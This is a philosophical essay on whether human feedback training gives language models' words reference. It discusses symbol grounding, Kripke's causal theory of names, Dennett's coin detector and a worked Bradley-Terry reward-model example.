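# Whether human feedback passes raters' meanings on to language models

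## The problem of meaning from text, and the reply from human feedback

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. In a later stage, feedback training, people called raters compare, score or correct the model's answers, and developers use this feedback to adjust the model towards answers that raters prefer.

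Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words are about anything. When a chatbot produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", "Madrid" might stand for the city, or it might just be a shape that readers take for the city's name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentence has no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires a speaker with certain intentions and language models have none. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that the sentence has its ordinary meaning and can be true. They do not assume that the chatbot has a mind.

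One reply to the sceptics is that raters live in the world, know what their words are about, and use that knowledge when they judge the model's answers. If feedback passes this knowledge on to the model, the model's words are connected to the world through people. Whether the reply works depends on what information a rating contains, and a single rating contains very little.

### Two thought experiments about learning from text

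The classic form of the worry is the symbol grounding problem, which the psychologist Stevan Harnad described in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. For a learner who already speaks another language, this would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language would go endlessly from one unknown sign to the next. Harnad thinks this second learner's task is impossible, and that a machine that handles symbols purely by their shape is in a similar position to that learner.

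The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated this worry with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English-speaking castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back the sort of thing B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has had access only to form, the observable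 shapes of language. They take meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, namely what people intend to communicate. On their account, A finds the replies meaningful because A alone makes sense of them.

When Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day models answer such requests sensibly, so *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the story with an octopus that the castaways may never detect. However good the octopus's messages are, the question remains whether "coconut" in them has anything to do with coconuts. The same question applies to language models, even though they work on vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind, because a vector that relates only to other vectors seems no more connected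 to coconuts than such a symbol. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this challenge needs an answer, and they think that models can meet it.

Bender and Koller's thesis covers systems that learn from form alone, and the reply from human feedback relies on that limit. Where the data contain something more, they allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". They mention dialogues with marks that show whether an exchange succeeded, and program code with unit tests, which are short checks that pair an input with the output the code should give. A rating seems to resemble both, since someone who understands an answer marks whether it was any good. For the unit tests, Bender and Koller add the condition that developers must equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. Developers do something similar in feedback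 training, because the training procedure treats a rating as a verdict on the text and not as more text to predict.

### Reference, original content and derived content

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "Canberra" and the city. A word or an inner state is grounded when it is connected to the world in whatever way lets it be about things in the world. Computer scientists also use "grounding" for other things, such as a chatbot's link to a database of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses of the term and argue that only the one tied to reference bears on the problem. They reason that a link from a word to a picture or a database entry only connects it to another representation, which needs its own connection to the world.

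Original content is meaning that a state has independently of anyone's intentions or interpretation. Perceptions are a common candidate, since a person's visual system can register an edge without anyone interpreting it. Derived content is meaning that a thing has because of the intentions, use or meaning of something else. Harnad's example is a book, whose printed symbols mean something only because of the meanings in people's heads. According to the reply from feedback, the model's content is derived, but derived content is enough for its words to refer.

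What a word refers to can also differ from what a speaker means by it. In a 1977 example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" one asks. "Raking the leaves," says the other. The semantic reference of the name "Jones" is Jones. The speaker's reference is Smith, the man they see and, in another sense, are talking about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask only about the words that models produce and set aside whether a model itself refers to anything. Stone and Stojnić draw a similar distinction for the sentence about Madrid. The reply from feedback also concerns semantic reference, so it could succeed even if no chatbot ever meant anything.

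Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that what words mean can be separated so easily from what speakers intend. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", they argue, the speaker's intention settles whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They say the same of every expression, because marks and sounds could bear endlessly many interpretations and something has to select one. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that context can select it. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the neighbouring sentences or the model's internal vectors can reveal whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird. This explains how an observer could tell which sense applies. It is less clear that it explains what makes that sense the right one, which was Hattiangadi and Schoubye's question. If they are right, somebody's intentions must determine what the model's words mean, and the raters' intentions are among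 the few candidates.

### How feedback training works

Developers turned to raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with games, where winning supplies the reward. It traces the use of human preferences from a 2017 paper on learning rewards to the instruction-following models of 2022. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Before it begins, the model is pretrained and usually trained further on examples of instructions with good responses. The method then runs roughly as follows.

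1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters choose the better answer, or rank them all, by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. If several raters judge the same answers, the developers combine the verdicts, for example by majority.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt with an answer and returns a score.
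4. The language model produces fresh answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

Raters don't need to see the new answers in the last step. By then, the reward model is what *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls a surrogate for human feedback.

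The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the function sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and prefers answer a, "Canberra", to answer b, "Sydney". Early in its training, the reward model might score a at 0.2 and b at 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the formula gives a 38% probability that a rater prefers "Canberra". Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the scores to reduce this penalty. Here the penalty is about 0.97. If, after many such comparisons, a scores 2.0 and b scores 0.5, the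 difference is 1.5, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty falls to about 0.20.

Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. For the question of meaning, it matters more that the rater has put in so little. The rater may have lived in Canberra for years, but the record shows only that a beat b. A rater who tossed a coin, or who liked the look of the word, could have left the same record. If feedback carries reference, it must do so through many such choices and the way they came about, because no single record contains it.

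Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The most popular, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of answers that raters chose and lowers the probability of answers they rejected. The same formula applies, except that an answer's score now comes from how much more probable the model makes it than it did before the adjustment. Raters contribute the same thing in both methods.

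### The reply as an argument

The reply from feedback has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters' words refer to things in the world.
2. Raters' judgements of the model's answers depend on what the words in those answers refer to.
3. Those judgements shape the model.
4. So the model's words have derived reference: they refer to what the raters' words refer to.

In the example, the rater's word "Canberra" refers to a city. The rater picks answer a because that city is the capital. The choice makes the model more likely to answer the question with "Canberra". According to the argument, the word in the model's output therefore refers to that city too.

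The second premise has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, raters must understand the answers to judge them. On the strong reading, their verdicts must depend on the facts about the referent, so that if Sydney had been the capital, the rater would have chosen b. How far real ratings meet the stronger condition depends on what developers ask raters to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' own judgements to new cases, supply independent evidence about some matter, or, as representatives of the public, exercise a kind of authority over how the system should behave. A rater who gives evidence on whether an answer is true comes closest to the strong reading. A rater who applies company policy or says which answer is nicer may satisfy only the weak one.

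The step from the premises to the conclusion also needs support, because shaping something by judgements that have content does not always pass the content on. A gardener who expects storms from the west may clip a hedge lower on that side. The expectation shapes the hedge without making the hedge about the weather. A defender of the reply therefore has to say what is different about feedback training. One candidate is the intentions of the people who build and use the system. Another is the selection account, also called teleosemantics, on which a state represents what it was selected or trained to carry information about. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this account to feedback training. A rival explanation of the same conclusion appeals to chains of use instead of raters. In such a chain, a name passes from those who first gave it, through a series of speakers, to later users.

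Seven cases, some real and some imagined, put pressure on different steps.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A name that the model learned from text before any rating | Whether the conclusion needs the raters at all |
| A coin detector and a bank's automatic message | The move from shaping to derived reference, when designers and users supply the content |
| Raters who judge only factual accuracy | The same move, with the second premise in its strong reading |
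| The raters of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2022 | The second and third premises, in a real training process |
| The same text with different raters | Whether judgements can settle which thing a word refers to |
| Raters who are mistaken | The second premise, when judgement and fact part ways |
| Raters who rely on others, and models used as raters | The first premise |

### Two senses of "derived"

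According to the conclusion, the model's reference is derived, which can mean two things. First, the content may have come from other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned the word, and everything they believe about uranium, from teachers and books. Their word still refers to uranium, however a listener interprets them. Second, the content may exist only while others interpret it. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like an English sentence. A passer-by can read the tracks as a sentence, but they have no meaning without a reader.

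Coelho Mollo and Millière, who use the uranium example, distinguish how a representation comes to have content from whether it has any content apart from what interpreters ascribe to it. Any content a language model's representations have plainly depends on people for its origin, but the grounding problem concerns whether they have such content at all.

The reply from feedback has to be that language models have content that came about through the raters and no longer needs an interpreter. A sceptic could accept the weaker claim that the content depends on an interpreter, since even the octopus's messages have meaning in the sense that A can read them. Some critics deny that models have any meaning beyond this. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's restatement of *The Vector Grounding Problem* for the Brains Blog, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning enters these systems only from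 outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. But meaning depends on these people in different ways. Writing the text and setting the targets are part of the model's history and would still have happened if every reader vanished tomorrow, so only the interpreting has to continue. Stegemann also correctly points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, but the reply is not a claim that models understand anything.

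*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions that a causal link inherited from human language use might not be enough for grounding either, unless learning or selection has also given the system functions that involve the world. Feedback training is an obvious candidate for providing such functions. On the other side, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) argues that even a model's novel sentences may inherit their meaning from the human text behind them. If so, the sentences may already have meaning before raters give any feedback, and the feedback may make no difference.

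So we can ask three questions about the cases. Does feedback carry reference from raters to the model, or only record which answers they liked? If it does carry reference, does it add anything to what the model already has from its training text? And does the link break when raters are wrong about the things they are judging?

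## A name learned from text before any rating

Suppose developers train a model on text that includes a biography with the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", an example from Lederman and Mahowald. During pretraining, the model receives the words "Shakespeare was born in" and gives a probability to every possible continuation. If "1564" gets a low probability, the training procedure changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make "1564" more likely after those words. The procedure repeats this over a huge number of passages, including many in which "Shakespeare" is the word to predict. After pretraining, someone types "The author of Hamlet was" and the model continues with "Shakespeare".

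Before raters have judged any of its outputs, a language model is awkward to talk to. Koch points out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that it might answer "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" But it already produces names in fluent sentences. If "Shakespeare" refers to the poet in those sentences, later feedback from raters cannot be the reason.

### How a name travels

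The usual starting point is Saul Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). On this account, someone first fixes what the name refers to, either in the presence of the thing, as parents do with a baby, or with a description, as when an astronomer names whatever planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus. The name then passes from speaker to speaker and in time reaches people who have never met its bearer. In Kripke's example, someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace can refer to him without understanding any of his theories or being able to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. Even a speaker whose beliefs about Feynman are mostly false can refer to him.

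Everyone alive today refers to Shakespeare through a chain like this, much of it written. A language model's lack of contact with him therefore puts it in no worse position than a schoolchild.

Kripke adds a condition. People who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. An unbroken causal path connects the emperor to the aardvark's name, but that name refers to the aardvark, so a causal path is not enough. A causal path also connects the poet to the "Shakespeare" in the model's output, and the dispute is about whether anything in pretraining preserves the name's reference as the intention does for people.

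### Words with histories

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's training text consists of forms with particular histories of referential use, and that these histories matter even if the model has no way of discovering them. They are replying to the common view that language models, like Bender and Koller's octopus, have access only to form. They imagine Luke, a logic student who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-sentence article. When Luke sends a text message about Peano, the name refers to Peano because Luke's use of it traces back to Peano. A model trained on the same article seems closer to Luke than to the ants, whose tracks trace back to nobody.

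Their other main example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. Before the rise of chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The speakers' beliefs cannot explain this difference, which Mandelkern and Linzen attribute to the word's history.

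They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. Izzy's only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to send sensible messages, some of them about Peano. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. The example gives us good reason to think that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person and can presumably intend to use words as other people do, so the example doesn't show that a system without intentions could also refer.

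Mandelkern and Linzen think that to refer to something with a word, a speaker needs at most a lightweight intention, an implicit tendency to go along with the community's use of the word, which even a small child can have. They leave open whether a language model can have one.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history explains its reference. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, which is absent from that history, but it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every time people on Earth have pointed at water, they have also pointed at something containing oxygen, so the word traces back to both. Ostertag argues that ordinary speakers' deference to chemists, who distinguish the two, doesn't solve the problem, because chemists' use of the word varies with the task. A chemist who asks for more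 water for a warm bath will accept something that would ruin an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

A similar puzzle arises for "Shakespeare", because the name traces back equally to the poet and to his right hand. But this puzzle is about how the name first got its reference. Whatever made it name the man and not his hand happened centuries before anyone trained a language model. The model only has to take over the reference people already fixed, and a history of referential use includes whatever those people did and thought to fix it.

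Ostertag also raises a simpler objection that is harder to answer. On Kripke's account, each speaker who picks up a name, including the last in the chain, must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they got it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but doubts that either is the case.

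Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument from history for a narrow class of expressions but warn against drawing general conclusions about reference from it. They write as internalists, who explain the meaning of words by what is in speakers' minds and not by links to outside things. Their warning is fair for words such as "every" or "might", which don't stand for things in the way names do. But it hardly weakens the argument for "Shakespeare", which is the same kind of word as "Peano".

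### What could replace the missing intention

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that what chatbots produce is literally meaningless because they don't repeat anything intentionally. On an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Kaplan, only intentional repetition can extend the chain of a name, so a causal chain from the training text to a chatbot's output, which may well exist, is not enough.

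Koch answers that a language model's design can take the place of an intention to use a name as others do. People mostly use names automatically, without forming this intention each time. Once they have learned a name, Koch argues, it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it for something else. They need to do something more only when they first pick up the name, to make sure that later uses continue earlier ones, and they do this by forming an intention. Developers achieve the same effect in a language model by building it to apply words just as the training text does. A pretrained model cannot decide to use a name for something else, such as calling an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch admits that developers could build a system that departs from human usage, but they don't do so in pretraining.

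Whether this works depends on the purpose of Kripke's condition. If the condition is only meant to exclude people who give old names to new things, the model's design may do that just as well. But the intention it requires may also be what makes a sound a use of the name. A parrot that squawks "Napoleon" hasn't given the name to anything else, yet it is doubtful that the parrot refers to the emperor. Koch's argument depends on the first reading, while Kripke's aardvark example is consistent with both. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals instead to the programmers' intentions.

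In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green thinks that Koch has overlooked implicit intentions, like those behind walking or eating, which fall between an explicit intention to use a name as others do and no intention at all. If a speaker who had just said "Obama" several times told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him. Merely lacking a contrary intention therefore seems too weak a condition for referring to someone.

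But Green also thinks that models don't need any of this for their words to have meaning. Green's argument uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Someone who speaks no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it may be true. Dust that settles in the shape of the same sentence contains no words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Grammar does influence what language models produce, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meaning. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "every". Its weak point is that the speaker in the example presumably intends to produce a Swahili sentence, and it is unclear how much of the meaning depends on that intention.

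Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that intentions can be implicit, but argue that language models lack even implicit ones. On their account, a person who learns the name "Peano" acquires a concept of Peano, which explains the person's later use of the name. To then call an aardvark "Peano", the person would need a second concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find nothing comparable in a language model, because its training concerns which tokens (words or pieces of words) follow which. Any implicit beliefs it had would therefore be about tokens, and any implicit intention would be to predict the next one.

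Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. They argue that if a famous boxer were the main source of the vector, the name would refer to him even when the model was telling some other Muhammad his credit score. However, the name has a single vector only when it enters the model. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models then replace this vector, layer by layer, with vectors that depend on the surrounding words. A model can therefore process the name differently in a conversation about boxing and in one about credit. This answers the technical part of the objection, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that a difference between vectors is not an intention.

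### Photocopies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald avoid the question of whether the model has intentions by comparing it to machines that plainly have none. They call meaning basic when an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produces the words directly. Words have derivative meaning, a form of derived content, when their meaning comes from a suitable causal connection to words with basic meaning. If a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make a copy.

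Unlike a photocopier, a language model also writes sentences that no one has written before. To see how these could inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with the simplest kind of language model, a unigram model, which picks single words at random in proportion to how often they occur in its training text. They treat each pick as a copy of one word from the text, so when the model produces "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, just as it does on the photocopy.

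Suppose the model picks each word at random according to its frequency in the training text, where "Shakespeare" makes up one in 10,000 words, "was" one in 100, "born" one in 5,000, "in" one in 50 and "1564" one in 100,000. The chance that five picks in a row give "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is the product of these fractions, about one in 25 quadrillion. "1564 in born was Shakespeare" is equally likely because the model ignores word order, so the sensible sentence would appear only by luck. Lederman and Mahowald judge that each of its words has a meaning but the sentence as a whole has none, because nothing about how the words came together derives from the way people combine them.

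Next they imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and possibly nobody has ever thought it, but it seems to mean something. The name comes from one place in the data and the structure from another, and the program reliably preserves both.

They use this program to explain what they call causal sensitivity. Roughly, a model is causally sensitive to some property of its training text if it passes two tests:

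1. Given text with the property, it would reliably produce text with the property.
2. Given text without the property, it would reliably produce text without it.

They treat these tests as a guide, not a definition. The property also has to be the right one, and they propose intelligibility. A piece of text is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Being grammatical is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense.

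A bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, probably falls short of this. It might write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "plays" would be just as likely after "Einstein wrote". Large language models seem to pass both tests. Their output is almost always intelligible, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Their factual errors don't count against the account, because a false sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

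Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models fail the tests if one applies them carefully. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same words and grammar as English but very different meanings. The text would look the same, so the model would have the same weights and produce the same output. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that usually accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

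But this thought experiment changes what the text means without making it less intelligible, since speakers of English* would understand it. A photocopier would also produce identical pages in both situations, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning. On the derivative account, the model's output would mean one thing if English speakers had written the training text and another if English* speakers had. As the English* case shows, this account has the unusual implication that nobody could tell from the weights alone what the model's words refer to. Grindrod describes a related case, a model trained on an artificial language that nobody has ever interpreted. The model could predict that language very well, but its words would have no reference to inherit.

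Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better objection to the comparison with photocopies. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the copier left the text alone. A careless enough hand copy could lose that meaning. A new sentence about Shakespeare from a model has no original, so it has no author's intentions to preserve. Lederman and Mahowald have to say that the model's general sensitivity to intelligible text can take the place of a particular author's intentions. Their account can assume less for a single name, because people have used "Shakespeare" for the poet many times in the training text. Someone could therefore accept the derivative account for names but reject it for whole sentences.

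Sceptics who say the outputs have no meaning still have to explain why people learn so much from them. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a children's camp on two odd days. It suggested almost a dozen, all real, and Klein enrolled the children in one. Stone and Stojnić also point out that people who complain about a chatbot's made-up quotations assume that its other quotations could refer to real sources.

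Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers give such text an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Mallory compares this to a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop, as a banana might be if an actor used it to stab Caesar. Mallory also compares chatbots to scientific instruments, to explain how people can learn from such a game. On this view, Klein could find a real camp by using a name that, strictly speaking, referred to nothing. Both sides can therefore explain why the names are useful, so their usefulness can't settle whether they refer to anything.

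### What this leaves for raters

If the training text does pass on reference, a model's names can refer without human feedback. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such feedback isn't critical for meaning, since models trained without it also produce apparently meaningful text in the same way. On their account, "Shakespeare" refers to the poet before any rating and still does afterward. Raters can affect how often the name appears and in which sentences.

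Grindrod adds that it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, for example, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. This argument is weaker than it looks, because small events can matter a great deal for reference; naming a baby, for instance, takes only a moment. The better argument is that reference could plausibly get into the model without raters.

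That argument concerns the words a model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière are interested in the model's internal states, and Grindrod distinguishes the two questions. A name could refer because of its history even if nothing inside the model represented the poet, so raters might still contribute to what the model represents.

Things look different if reference requires an intention and models have none, because raters do have intentions. They normally understand "Shakespeare" in the usual way, and would mark a model's answers down if it started to use the name for an aardvark. One could therefore extend Koch's idea and say that raters help to keep the model's use of names in line with everyone else's. But raters see only a small sample of answers. Suppose "Shakespeare" appeared in some of them and "Marlowe" in none. If "Marlowe" refers to Marlowe anyway, then "Shakespeare" presumably didn't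 need the raters' help either. If it doesn't, the reference of a name depends on whether it happened to come up in a comparison. Neither option is attractive for someone who thinks that raters supply the missing intention.

Kripke's condition applies to the person who learns the name, and the rater is not learning it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an intention each time someone uses a word, and a rater who took "bat" to mean the animal in an answer last year is not there when the model produces the word today. They do describe a case in which someone else's intention settles what a word means. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't know which kind of bat, and reports that "someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". Her word means whatever the first speaker meant because she is deferring to that speaker, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model cannot defer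 to anyone.

An intention could fill the gap only if someone formed it in advance and it was general enough to cover names and sentences that nobody had yet seen. People who design machines often have intentions of this kind.

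## A coin detector and a bank message: content given by designers and users

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) uses a soft-drink machine to examine how people's purposes can give meaning to a state inside a device. The machine's designers intend it to accept any genuine coin of the right kind, including coins not yet minted.

### The detector that moved to Panama

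Dennett's machine is American-made and contains a coin-testing device. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state that Dennett labels Q, which means roughly "US quarter here now". It sometimes makes mistakes, such as rejecting a real quarter or going into state Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless metal disc. But physics explains why it accepts a good slug just as well as why it accepts a quarter. Someone who studied only the mechanism could call it a detector of quarters or slugs, and then accepting a slug would be no mistake. For Dennett, it is a quarter detector only because the people who design, build, own and use it share the intention that it detect quarters.

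Dennett then moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the two coins have the same size, weight and material, though they look different. A standard vending machine can't tell them apart. Dennett supposes that the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the American machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. The same physical state now means "quarter-balboa here now", and he renames it QB.

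| Object that the machine accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Mistake | Mistake |

The machine's physical make-up can't explain the difference between the two countries, because it is the same in both and would be the same in a machine that Panama's government had ordered for quarter-balboas. Dennett explains the difference by what somebody chose the machine to do. If the franchise-holder chose it for quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts in Panama counts as a correct detection, even if its counter still shows ten years of US quarters. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones gain a meaning once somebody notices the machine is useful and starts using it.

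The franchise-holder keeps the machine because of what it detects. Nobody keeps the gardener's hedge to find out about storms, which helps explain what is missing in that case. A defender of the reply from feedback can therefore say that judgements pass on content when people use them to adapt something for a job that involves the world.

### Borrowed content

When Dennett brought up coin testers in a discussion, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called them irrelevant, saying that John Searle was right that artefacts have only derived content. Stone and Stojnić quote Searle's line that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something. Dennett illustrates the intuition with an encyclopedia turned into a question-answering program. Naive users might think they were talking to a person, but on this intuition the program would still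 be a tool for looking things up, and its answers would be about things only because of how people use it.

In Searle's best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that pairs strings of Chinese symbols with other strings to send back. People outside might take the answers for a native speaker's, but the person inside has no idea what any symbol means. Searle thinks it would make no difference if some of the symbols came from a robot's camera, since they would just be more symbols to the person inside.

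A follower of Searle could extend the Chinese room argument to ratings. Suppose Chinese speakers outside the room graded the answers, and someone rewrote the rulebook to earn better grades. The answers would improve, but the person inside still wouldn't know what they were about. On this view, feedback makes a model a better tool, and "Canberra" in its answers is about the city only because people interpret it that way. A defender of the reply from feedback would have to show that the word's meaning doesn't depend only on people's interpretation.

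Dennett accepts that the coin detector's content is derived, but thinks that human content is derived too. He imagines someone who wants to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 to see the 25th century. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, so this person first builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find power, avoid danger and compete or cooperate with other robots. It also has to make its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for the sleeper. On Searle's view, all the robot's content is derived from the person who built it, however clever the robot becomes.

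But the biologist Richard Dawkins similarly describes living things, including people, as survival machines that natural selection has built for their genes. Dennett argues that if a machine's content is borrowed because something designed the machine for a purpose other than its own, then ours is borrowed too. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make, just as the franchise-holder favoured the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas.

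Searle's side has the obvious answer that the robot's states can get their meaning from the sleeper's thoughts, whereas natural selection has no thoughts from which ours could get theirs. Dennett sees the difficulty and replies that meaning has to start somewhere, and that a process which represents nothing is the right place for it to start. People who think that thoughts have meaning of their own are unlikely to find this convincing. But the comparison makes it harder to dismiss a state's content merely because it came from a process of selection, since the same objection would apply to human thoughts.

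On Dennett's view, a language model's content needn't be second-rate just because raters helped shape the model. If training has fitted the model to answer questions about Canberra, its states could be about Canberra in much the same way as a person's are. But two features of Dennett's view limit how much this helps the reply from feedback.

Dennett gives up the idea that there is always a fact about what a state or word means. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas they have met is methane, but they know no chemistry and would call acetylene "glug" too. Dennett thinks no fact settles whether "glug" means methane or a wider class of gases, so none settles whether they would be wrong about acetylene. A model's words could be just as indefinite wherever raters' choices fit two descriptions equally well. Dennett can treat models and people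 alike partly because he, unlike Searle, doesn't require people's meanings to always be definite.

The franchise-holder also didn't adjust the machine at all. Developers would be doing the same thing if they took a model straight from pretraining and used it to answer geography questions. If choosing something for a job is enough to give it content, ratings are only one way to give a model such content.

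The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose view Dennett discusses, would give training a larger role. Dretske distinguishes functions that people assign to a thing from functions it acquires through its own learning. He told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original content when it was created but might acquire it through such learning. Fodor objected that the line between learning and later use is arbitrary because nothing marks the end of learning. The line is clearer for a language model, because developers usually stop adjusting its weights before they release it. That doesn't answer Dennett's point that a device can get a new function after its learning is over. It also leaves open whether a model that learns from verdicts about cities has learned anything from the cities themselves.

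### The message to Samuel

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a draft from October 2025, the philosopher Samuel C. Wheeler III applies similar ideas to names. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with a son who is also called Samuel. Both are customers of Bank of America, and the account receives automated emails that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is for one of them in particular, yet nobody at the bank was thinking of either when the computer sent it.

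Wheeler explains what the name in a bank message refers to by what people did earlier. One customer named Samuel filled in a form at the bank and meant himself by the name, and the bank's computer handled the later steps. The programmers and employees had a general intention that the name in each message should refer to the right customer. Wheeler borrows Searle's term "collective intentionality" for intentions that people share in a joint project, here one involving the bank and its clients. These intentions can persist even when no one is thinking about them.

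Wheeler denies that a language model gets its names in the same way, through a chain that leads back to people who used them. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books, and what Kant or A. J. Ayer meant would make no difference to the count. Wheeler thinks pretraining likewise uses text as data about which words follow which, so it never uses a name as a name.

This argument is insufficient. A photocopier also ignores meaning, yet its copies are still meaningful, and a language model reproduces much more of how people use names than a count of the word "and" does. Wheeler also asked ChatGPT, which agreed that it doesn't continue the chains. Its agreement adds little support, since ChatGPT attributed its accuracy about its own workings to public documents in its training data.

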